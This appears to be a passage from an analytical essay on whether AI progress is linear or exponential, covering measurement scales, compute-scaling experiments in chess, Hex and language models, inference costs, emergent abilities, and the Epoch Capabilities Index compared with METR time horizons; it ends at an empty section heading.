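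Real tests often fail this check because some tests separate strong models from weak ones much more sharply than others. Even if they passed, conjoint measurement could not settle the choice between Elo and ExpElo, though it can rule out many other arbitrary ways of stretching a scale. In a standard example of a joint effect, the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature divided by its pressure. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and the data fit both forms equally well.

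Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. Mercury, alcohol and other liquids expand at slightly different rates as they warm, so thermometers that use different liquids but agree at two temperatures disagree in between. The physicist Ernst Mach held that there was no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people chose one as the standard. Philosophers who disagree with him point out that scientists keep making their instruments more accurate, which is hard to explain if there is nothing to be accurate about. Lewis hopes, without much confidence, that a theory might one day do for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature. He notes that thermometers disagreed only slightly, while different measures of AI produce curves of different shapes.

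### A gap that grows, stays the same or shrinks

In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, the economists Bond and Lang (2012) showed how much the choice of scale can matter when measuring the gap in reading scores between black and white children in the United States. On the usual scales, the gap widens in the first years of school. Researchers had looked for causes of the widening, but that search makes sense only if a point means the same for a beginner as for a fluent reader.

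Suppose two pupils score 16 and 9 on a reading test, then 64 and 49 a few years later. The gap between them has grown from 7 points to 15. If we take the square root of each score, the gap is 1 both times. If we take logarithms, the gap shrinks. The order of the four scores is the same in every case.

Bond and Lang applied such order-preserving changes to two large surveys that followed children from the start of kindergarten through third grade. Plausible changes of scale reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. They concluded that the choice of scale probably produced all of the growth up to first grade and part of the growth after that.

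Bond and Lang wrote in a later paper, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, that the data are compatible with almost any trend, including a gap that starts small and declines, if one assumes nothing about the scores except their order. They therefore replaced each score with the average schooling that children with that score in that grade eventually completed. The gap still grew rapidly in the early grades, but after they corrected for errors in the test scores, it was large and roughly constant.

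The second paper is the more useful precedent for AI because it replaces an arbitrary unit with a meaningful one, a year of schooling. People have reasons to care about schooling apart from the test. A year of schooling is still an imperfect measure of reading ability, and another outcome, such as adult earnings, might give a different curve.

### What a metric would need to settle the dispute

A metric used to judge whether growth is linear or exponential should have units that mean something outside the test, because rescaling it would then lose that meaning. In weather forecasting, lead time is measured in days. Plotting two to the power of the number of days would give an exponential curve, but a farmer deciding when to harvest plans in days. The rise in lead time of about one day per decade is therefore better evidence of linear progress than the chess graph is, at least for people whose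 benefit grows in proportion to the length of the warning.

The unit also has to measure what people want to know. Lewis compares AI tests with footballers' sprint times. Speed is measured on a ratio scale, and faster players tend to be better, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

Most AI benchmarks, which report the percentage of tasks solved, have no such unit. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* points out that the choice of tasks determines how far apart the scores are. For example, a model might master one more level of difficulty each year for four years. If a benchmark has 25 tasks at each level, the model's score rises steadily (25, 50, 75, 100). If the four levels have 10, 20, 30 and 40 tasks, the score rises faster each year (10, 30, 60, 100). If they have 40, 30, 20 and 10, it rises more slowly each year (40, 70, 90, 100). Similarly, a sudden gain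 of 60 problems on a mathematics benchmark might mean that the model got much better at mathematics, or that it learned a single skill that all 60 problems required.

The range studied should avoid ceilings and floors. Scores with a maximum have to level off, as in protein folding. Switching to a scale with no upper end, such as the odds of a correct answer, doesn't solve this, because errors in the answer key still limit the score. If five of a benchmark's 1,000 listed answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 99.5%, or odds of 199 to 1. A floor also hides progress, because a model that solves none of the tasks may still be getting closer to solving them.

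Researchers should also choose the metric before they see the trend. Any rising curve can be rescaled into any other, so someone who chooses afterwards can get whatever rising shape they like, even without meaning to. Elo does well by this standard. Benchmarks do less well because their designers tend to pick tasks that separate the current models, so the scale depends partly on the models it later measures. The *ADELE technical blog* describes how to reduce this problem by defining a set of basic capabilities in advance instead of extracting them from the models' scores. A scale fixed in advance can still have meaningless intervals.

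The conclusion should also hold when the scale changes. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts Stevens's argument that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same across equally legitimate versions of a scale. It is hard to decide which versions are legitimate. If the rule allowed every change that preserves order, no claim about linear or exponential growth would pass, as Bond and Lang found with test scores. It is more reasonable to require that the conclusion hold on every scale that is equally justified as a measure of the thing in question. For chess, these scales include both Elo and winning odds, so the claim that progress is linear fails this test.

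The table applies these requirements to six kinds of metric.

| Metric | Meaning outside the test | Ceiling or floor | Choice made before the trend | Does the shape of the curve survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Yes, if each mistake has a known cost | Floor at zero, or higher if the answer key has mistakes | Usually | Only if the use of the program fixes the unit |
| Elo | Little outside the game | Perfect play, with draws hiding gains before that | Yes | No: linear in Elo, exponential in winning odds |
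| Benchmark score | Usually none | 0% and 100% | Often not, because designers aim at current models | No, though the ranking of models mostly does |
| Task duration | Yes: hours of skilled work | None in principle, but testers run out of long tasks | Depends on how testers chose the tasks | For hours of work, yes; for ability, not necessarily |
| Money | Yes | No fixed one | Yes | Yes, after adjusting for inflation, but it measures value and not capability |
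| Compute-equivalent gain | Yes: operations | None in principle, but undefined if extra computing power can't match the improvement | Usually | Yes, but it can't measure returns to computing power |

No metric in the table passes every test for capability in general. Task duration and money come closest, but each measures something narrower. Hours of work are the right unit for measuring how much labour a machine could replace. They are a doubtful unit of ability, because an expert may need an hour for something that takes a beginner a month, and few people would call the expert hundreds of times as intelligent.

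Compute-equivalent gain is the only one of these measures that stays the same however performance is rescaled. If an old chess program needs eight times as much computing power to play as well as a new one, the gain is eightfold whether performance is measured by Elo, winning odds or a plain ranking. This makes it a good way to compare progress in algorithms with progress in hardware. But it can't show whether returns to computing power diminish, because doubling the computing power counts as a twofold gain by definition, however little performance improves.

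The choice of scale for the vertical axis doesn't affect the answers to some practical questions, such as how much more computing power a program needs to beat a particular opponent or to halve a particular error.

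## Experiments that vary computing power and hold the rest fixed

The historical gain of about 73 Elo points per doubling of computing power in chess includes any gains from better programming. To isolate the effect of computing power, researchers have varied it while keeping the method fixed, both in board games and with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Most of these experiments show diminishing returns, though in some games the early doublings more than double a program's winning odds.

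### Chess programs against copies of themselves

Around 1980, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had copies of his champion chess machine, Belle, play each other, with one copy searching a ply deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points in Thompson's first experiment, which covered depths of three to eight plies, and 217 in his second, which went to nine. If an extra ply takes about 5.5 times as much computation, a common assumption at the time, it requires about two and a half doublings, so Belle gained roughly 90 to 100 points per doubling.

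The gains seemed to shrink little or not at all with depth, which surprised people who expected diminishing returns. But each match lasted only 20 games. In one, the five-ply copy scored 14.5 out of 20 against the four-ply copy. That suggests a gap of 168 Elo points, but by the usual formula for sampling error, the true gap could be anywhere from about 20 to 430. Heinz checked the other self-play experiments published up to 1997 and found that none had enough games to show whether returns diminished. He estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

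He then ran such matches himself with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the day. In seven matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games, one copy searched a ply deeper than the other, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. This time the returns diminished, with 95% statistical confidence. As both copies searched deeper, the one with the extra ply won less often, drew more often, and lost at about the same rate. The ratio of wins to losses therefore fell too, so the result doesn't depend on counting a draw as half a win.

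A test of Houdini 3, a program from 2013, covered a much wider range. The table shows five of its eleven doublings.

| Positions examined per move | Elo gain over half as many positions | Winning odds against the slower copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 303 | 5.7 |
| 32,000 | 208 | 3.3 |
| 256,000 | 136 | 2.2 |
| 1,024,000 | 115 | 1.9 |
| 4,096,000 | 79 | 1.6 |

The Elo gain per doubling of computing power fell by almost three quarters, so Houdini's returns in Elo were worse than logarithmic. An extra 120 Elo points doubles the odds of winning, so the odds grow in proportion to computing power if each doubling adds 120 points. Houdini gained more than that per doubling up to about half a million positions per move, and less after that.

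The gains flattened sooner for Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. An amateur experimenter who writes as Hippke gave one copy 90 seconds and the other 45 on a modern computer, and the copy with more time was only 14 points stronger. A hundred games are too few to measure so small a gap precisely, but it is far below the 70 points per doubling that chess programmers often quote. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) reports that estimates had fallen over the previous ten years, from 50 points per doubling to nearer 30.

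On fast machines, an unchanged program therefore gains less from each doubling of computing power than the historical trend line implies. The line stayed fairly straight because programmers kept replacing old programs with new ones.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke also estimated that Stockfish would be rated about 3,000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, a typical good processor of 1997, compared with 3,400 on the hardware of 2020. A good PC of 2021 ran the program about 560 times as fast as one from 1999, or about nine doublings, so Stockfish lost very roughly 40 rating points each time its speed halved.

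The reverse test, running an old program on a new computer, would show how much two decades of better hardware improve play on their own. Records of such tests are hard to find. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke searched a large rating list and found none. The list included Fritz 5.32, a program from 1997, but the testers had run it only on a computer from that period.

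### Programs that learn a game by playing it

Faster hardware helps AlphaZero and similar programs in two ways. They use training compute to play millions of games against themselves, which improves the neural network that evaluates positions, and inference compute to search ahead during a match. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) varied the training compute for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions during training and rated them by having them play each other.

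On every board, the best rating stayed flat at the level of random play until training compute reached a minimum. It then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, or 150 per doubling, and went flat again at perfect play. The slope was the same for all board sizes, but the rise began and ended at different amounts of compute. Adding one row and one column multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9 × 9 board needed more than 100,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board.

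Jones noticed that a Hex program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the time. A lottery gives the same result if each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. In this lottery, the odds of winning are exactly proportional to compute. Jones suggested that a Hex program might similarly acquire a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, but he thought he had too little evidence to rule out coincidence.

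Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar study on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players place a piece and then rotate part of the board. They measured strength in winning odds instead of Elo, and found a power law:

winning odds ∝ (training compute)^0.55

Doubling the compute multiplies the odds of winning by 1.46, a gain of 66 Elo points, and a tenfold increase multiplies them by 3.5. The exponent was the same for both games, although a Pentago player can have up to 288 moves to choose from and a Connect Four player at most seven. Chess and Go likewise had nearly the same slope in the historical record, despite their different branching factors.

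Neumann and Gros applied their formula to Jones's Hex results and got an exponent of about 1.3, higher than his two-thirds rule implies. At that exponent, doubling the compute more than doubles the odds of winning. They could not explain why Hex differed from their own games. One possibility they raise is that Jones made his networks both deeper and wider as they grew, while theirs only got wider.

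For programs of this type, the odds of winning can thus grow faster or slower than compute, depending on the game or perhaps on the design of the network. In all three games, Elo rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until the programs approach perfect play. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros excluded the largest networks from their fit because those networks were already within ten Elo points of a perfect player.

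Training and search can also substitute for each other. In Hex, ten times as much training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. This can save money for a developer who expects heavy use, since the program has to be trained only once.

### How a language model's error falls

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The typical p is about 1 in 400 at a loss of 6 and about 1 in 20 at a loss of 3.

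Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss on unseen text fell as a power law in training compute. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* restate their formula, which with their exponent for compute becomes

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. To halve the loss, C has to grow by some factor k for which k^0.05 = 2. That makes k equal to 2^20, or about a million.

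This formula has no floor, so it treats all of the loss as reducible. But nobody can predict text perfectly. A sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" could end in many ways. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind therefore included a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the floor, and the other two shrink as the model and its training data grow. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. If a developer divides it optimally between N and D, the reducible loss (the part above the floor) falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 90 times as much compute, instead of a million times as much. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula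 to data reconstructed from Hoffmann's graphs. With their exponents, the factor is about 50.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of Hoffmann's main model, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor. With 90 times as much compute, the loss would be about 1.81. That increase would halve the reducible part of the loss, the amount above the floor, but lower the total by only 6%.

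### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that people had misread these laws as good news. He defined accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so by Kaplan's formula the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord's figure for training data is the 11th power, and computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow even that fast. He concluded that the laws prove scaling is poor but predictable.

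Ord also thought that Hoffmann's results made things worse, because their curve bends away from a power law as compute grows. A floor on the loss would produce exactly this bend. Subtracting the floor leaves a power law about three times as steep as Kaplan's. Whether the newer results look worse or better therefore depends on whether we count error that no model could avoid. Even with the floor subtracted, each halving of the remaining loss takes 50 to 90 times as much compute as all the compute used before it, so Ord is right that the returns are poor.

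By his figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under Kaplan's formula, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only 19%. His paradox is that users still saw a clear leap each time.

One reply is that a small change in average loss can hide a large change in what a model can do. Suppose one token in 500 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. If nothing else changes, its average loss falls by ln(9)/500, or about 0.004, which is only about 0.2% of a loss of 1.94, even though the model has become much better at sums. A model may also lower its loss without becoming much more useful, for example by getting better at predicting commas.

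Neumann and Gros tested their networks on positions from a program that plays Connect Four perfectly, and found that the networks' loss on these positions was a poor predictor of how their playing strength would scale. A language model's usefulness may not follow its loss either.

Ord accepts much of this reply. He writes that AI's effects on the world may scale far better than its technical scores, and that companies could rationally pay thousands of times more if the result might replace a large share of human labour. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) takes a similar view of the resources required. Lu treats the compute in these formulas as an abstract amount of work, and diminishing returns as a rising practical burden that depends on how efficiently hardware and software do that work.

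### Letting models think for longer

Since 2024, developers have also improved language models by training them to reason step by step before they answer. They use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. RL uses training compute, and the reasoning uses additional inference compute because the model writes many more tokens per question.

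When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two graphs of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. One plotted accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. With compute on a logarithmic scale, both graphs showed roughly straight lines. Increasing inference compute about 100-fold raised accuracy from 20% to 80%, or nine percentage points per doubling. The same increase in RL compute raised accuracy from 33% to 66%, or five points per doubling.

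Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, concludes that RL typically needs a 10,000-fold increase in compute to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. The accuracies above imply a factor nearer 4,000. OpenAI's later figures, which Ord cites in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, show accuracy on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. The same arithmetic then gives a factor of about 7,000. These are rough readings from graphs, so the difference hardly matters, but 10,000 is at the high end.

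Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the slopes rest on few data points. It also cites an experiment in which one RL method improved more than twice as much as another each time compute was multiplied by the same factor. The experiment was much smaller in scale, but it suggests that the slope depends on the method and could get steeper. Epoch adds that RL can enable a model to do tasks it could not have done before with any amount of inference. For such tasks, there is no exchange rate between RL compute and inference compute.

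In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested inference compute more directly by giving models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt to break into computer systems. The success rate rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from large budgets than earlier ones did.

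McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended these tests to other subjects. They let six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, use much more computing power than testers usually allow. The table gives the average gains, and the last column converts them to a common unit.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
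|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

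Scores on TerminalBench rose only a little because the budget grew by only about a third. Per doubling, they rose almost as much as scores on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the largest budget. AISI also reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks, including TerminalBench, by about 25%. On HealthBench, 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

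Part of the logarithmic pattern may come from the choice of tasks. If a benchmark's easiest task took a million tokens, the next two million, the next four million and so on, each doubling of the token budget would solve one more task, so the score would rise with the logarithm of the budget. If the tasks took one million, two million, three million and so on, the score would rise in proportion to the budget. Benchmark designers rarely know in advance how many tokens each task will take.

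Human working time would be a less arbitrary unit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that, across 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens a model used followed a power law in the time a human expert would need. If the same relation holds when testers limit the token budget, the length of task a model can finish grows as a power law in inference compute, even where its benchmark score grows logarithmically.

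### Whether the extra cost lasts

A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone asks a question. Ord claims in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that progress has come to rely mainly on spending on inference. If so, each further gain would make AI more expensive to use, and progress should slow when users will no longer pay.

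Epoch AI replies that the cost of a given level of capability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell less sharply than the token count, but it still fell threefold in eight months. Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found rapid falls in the price of a given benchmark score, but noted that many record scores had come from using more expensive models.

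Epoch mentions two reasons why its trend may make AI look better than it is. Developers get some of the savings by training small models to imitate large ones, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks. Models below a certain size may also be unable to handle complex tasks, however well they are trained.

Ord and Epoch are partly talking about different customers. A customer who wants last year's capability can wait for its price to fall, but one who always wants the best available model pays the new price each time. Epoch's figures don't show whether the price of the best model is rising.

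Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a model may use more tokens because it thinks longer about the same task, or because it can now do a bigger one. Only the first makes the same task more expensive. In a separate analysis, Redwood estimated that the leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks they complete half the time, and that this percentage had not risen as the tasks got longer.

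If that estimate is right, inference costs are not yet the limit on AI use. The estimate is the best answer to Ord, but for a single model on a fixed set of tasks, each equal gain still takes a doubling of the budget, and at some point another doubling stops being worthwhile.

AISI and the security company Irregular suggest dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes to find the point where a larger token budget stops lowering the cost per success. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. A larger budget lowers the cost per success until the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost around $10, so even a task that succeeds one time in twenty would cost only about $200 per success.

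Whether a query is worth its price also depends on the value of solving the problem. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* agrees that logarithmic returns probably rule out very expensive queries for everyday use, but suggests that a $100,000 query could pay for itself if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to improve suddenly rather than smoothly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects tasks on which small models did no better than chance, but performance jumped once models were large enough. If such jumps are common, adding computing power might bring little improvement for a long time and then a great deal at once.

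Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) asked in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* whether the scoring rule creates the jump. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer, and each tenfold increase in training compute makes it ten percentage points more likely to get any given digit right. Suppose also, for simplicity, that mistakes in different digits are independent.

| Training compute | Chance of getting a digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all ten right |
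|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1 | 35% |

The number of wrong digits falls in a straight line, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test can also make progress undetectable. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably both score zero.

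Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they rescored the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how close each answer was to the right one, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other counting only the model's top choice among several options. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

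Wei replied that the strict scoring rule is often the one people care about. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is wrong, even if all the other digits are right. This is a good objection to calling the jumps a mirage, but a more forgiving score can still reveal progress before a jump, which helps people forecast it.

Du and colleagues (2024) challenged the idea that the scoring rule explains the jumps in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by training loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold and then improved, even under scores that give partial credit. The scoring rule therefore explains many of the jumps but probably not all. Even where the threshold is real, reaching a lower loss still takes many times more computing power.

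The scoring rule also affects the newer curves for inference compute. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt and gave it credit if any was correct. Such a curve can never fall, because a model that finds the right answer and then abandons it keeps the credit. In half of the attempts, they also told the model after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it.

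When they instead counted only the first or the last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't fall, because models that found a correct solution kept it. A user with no answer key usually has to rely on the last answer, unless there is a reliable way to pick the best of several. In a small pilot, using a language model as the judge recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

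## Two measures of AI progress that draw different curves

Two charts are often used to show how fast AI is improving. One plots the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. The best score rose roughly in a straight line, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The other chart comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It plots what METR calls the time horizon, which is how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon grew exponentially, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

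The formulas behind Epoch's and METR's charts are nearly identical, but a reader might conclude that AI progress is gradual after seeing only Epoch's chart, and the opposite after seeing only METR's.

### How Epoch combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can measure progress for only a few years. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026). Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. They can't score much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

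Epoch's index avoids this problem by joining easy and hard benchmarks into one scale. By mid-2026 it covered 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Models that have taken several of them show how hard each is relative to the others. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a percentage. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch notes that a benchmark with a steep curve will probably saturate quickly, because a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

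Suppose α is 1 and two models score 88% and 27% on the same benchmark. The curve puts the stronger model two units above the benchmark's difficulty and the weaker one one unit below, so they are three units apart. Epoch's software estimates C, D and α by finding the best fit to all the scores at once.

Like Elo, the index has no natural zero or unit. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch set both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Lewis points out that GPT-5 had scored 2.7 on an earlier version.

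Scores also move a little as Epoch adds results and refits its statistical model. Epoch first scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, then at 166. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 in Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Differences of a point or two between models therefore mean little. Even when overall scores are close, models can differ more in individual subjects. In Lee's comparison, Astra led on mathematics with 170, but on software engineering it had 164 and Fable 5.1 had 167.

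### How METR measures the length of a task

METR starts from tasks instead of benchmarks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

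P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If α is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a two-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, of succeeding at a half-hour task, and a 20% chance at an eight-hour task.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. METR says AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR hires don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the code might need much less time.

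### The same formula on two axes

Substituting C for log h and D for log t turns METR's formula into Epoch's. The main difference is that METR measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while Epoch has to infer it from the scores. Ability in METR's formula is log h, so if it rises by the same amount every year, the horizon h, in hours, rises exponentially.

The table compares four models for which both figures are available.

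| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon | Doublings of the horizon since GPT-4 | ECI points per doubling since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes | 0 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | about 40 minutes | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | about 40 hours | 9.4 | 4.3 |

Each doubling of the horizon has come with a gain of 4 to 5 ECI points throughout. Astra's horizon is the least well-supported figure. It comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes that update, relying on a report in The Information. By Faisal's account, recent models including Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the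 horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The rates match as well. Epoch estimates that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. At 4.3 points per doubling of the horizon, that is one doubling every 3.7 months. Four models are too few to prove a law, but the two charts are clearly consistent on how fast AI is improving. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis calls them essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. A reader who replied to the essay was "pretty certain" that they express the same thing in different units.

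As with Elo and winning odds in chess, the shape of the curve depends on whether one takes the logarithm. Thorstad asked for a metric that shows a consistent exponential increase, and METR's chart is the obvious candidate. It qualifies only if an hour of human work is a reasonable unit of capability.

### Hours as a unit of capability

METR found that an exponential curve fits the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date). It also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. This is good evidence that the horizon grows exponentially when measured in hours, but it can't show that capability does.

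Lewis argues that capability is not proportional to time horizon. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute gain would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined, which Lewis finds absurd for a minor version change. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was unusually high, and on the horizon at 80% reliability, the gain was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But other pairs of models give similar results. Measured in minutes, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

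Lewis's argument makes exponential growth in capability sound odd, but all exponential growth has the same property. If computing power doubles every two years, the last doubling adds more than all the previous ones together, yet nobody concludes that computing power is growing linearly. His objection therefore rests on an intuition that capability is different. He admits that our intuitions could be logarithmic, as our perception of brightness and sound roughly is.

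His better argument is that the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A child learning the times tables takes a few times longer over a sum than an adult, but an educated adult might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student finishes in an hour. Studies of human test-takers often model completion times this way, with ability and difficulty combining to multiply the time. If that is right, the exponential in METR's chart comes from how people slow down on hard tasks, and a machine whose ability rises steadily will appear to improve exponentially.

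A task's length therefore also depends on who does it. Lewis mentions that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on some tasks taken from METR's code. If METR used the engineers' times instead, an eight-hour task of this kind would become a task of about 48 minutes. If the engineers were ten times faster on every task, all the horizons would shrink tenfold, but the doubling time would stay the same.

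The percentage of METR's tasks that a model solves rises in a straight line while its horizon doubles repeatedly. Lewis found that each additional 6% of tasks solved goes with about one doubling of the horizon. The choice of tasks explains this figure. They take people from about two seconds to about 30 hours, a range of nearly 16 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across that range, each doubling would contain a little over 6% of them. As with other benchmarks, a different mix of tasks would give a different line.

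Measuring task length in hours still makes sense for estimating how much labour AI could replace, and even Lewis thinks "twice as long tasks" is a reasonable stand-in for "twice as productive", with many caveats. For intelligence more broadly, there is no clear reason to consider hours more correct than their logarithm.

### Whether ECI points are equal steps

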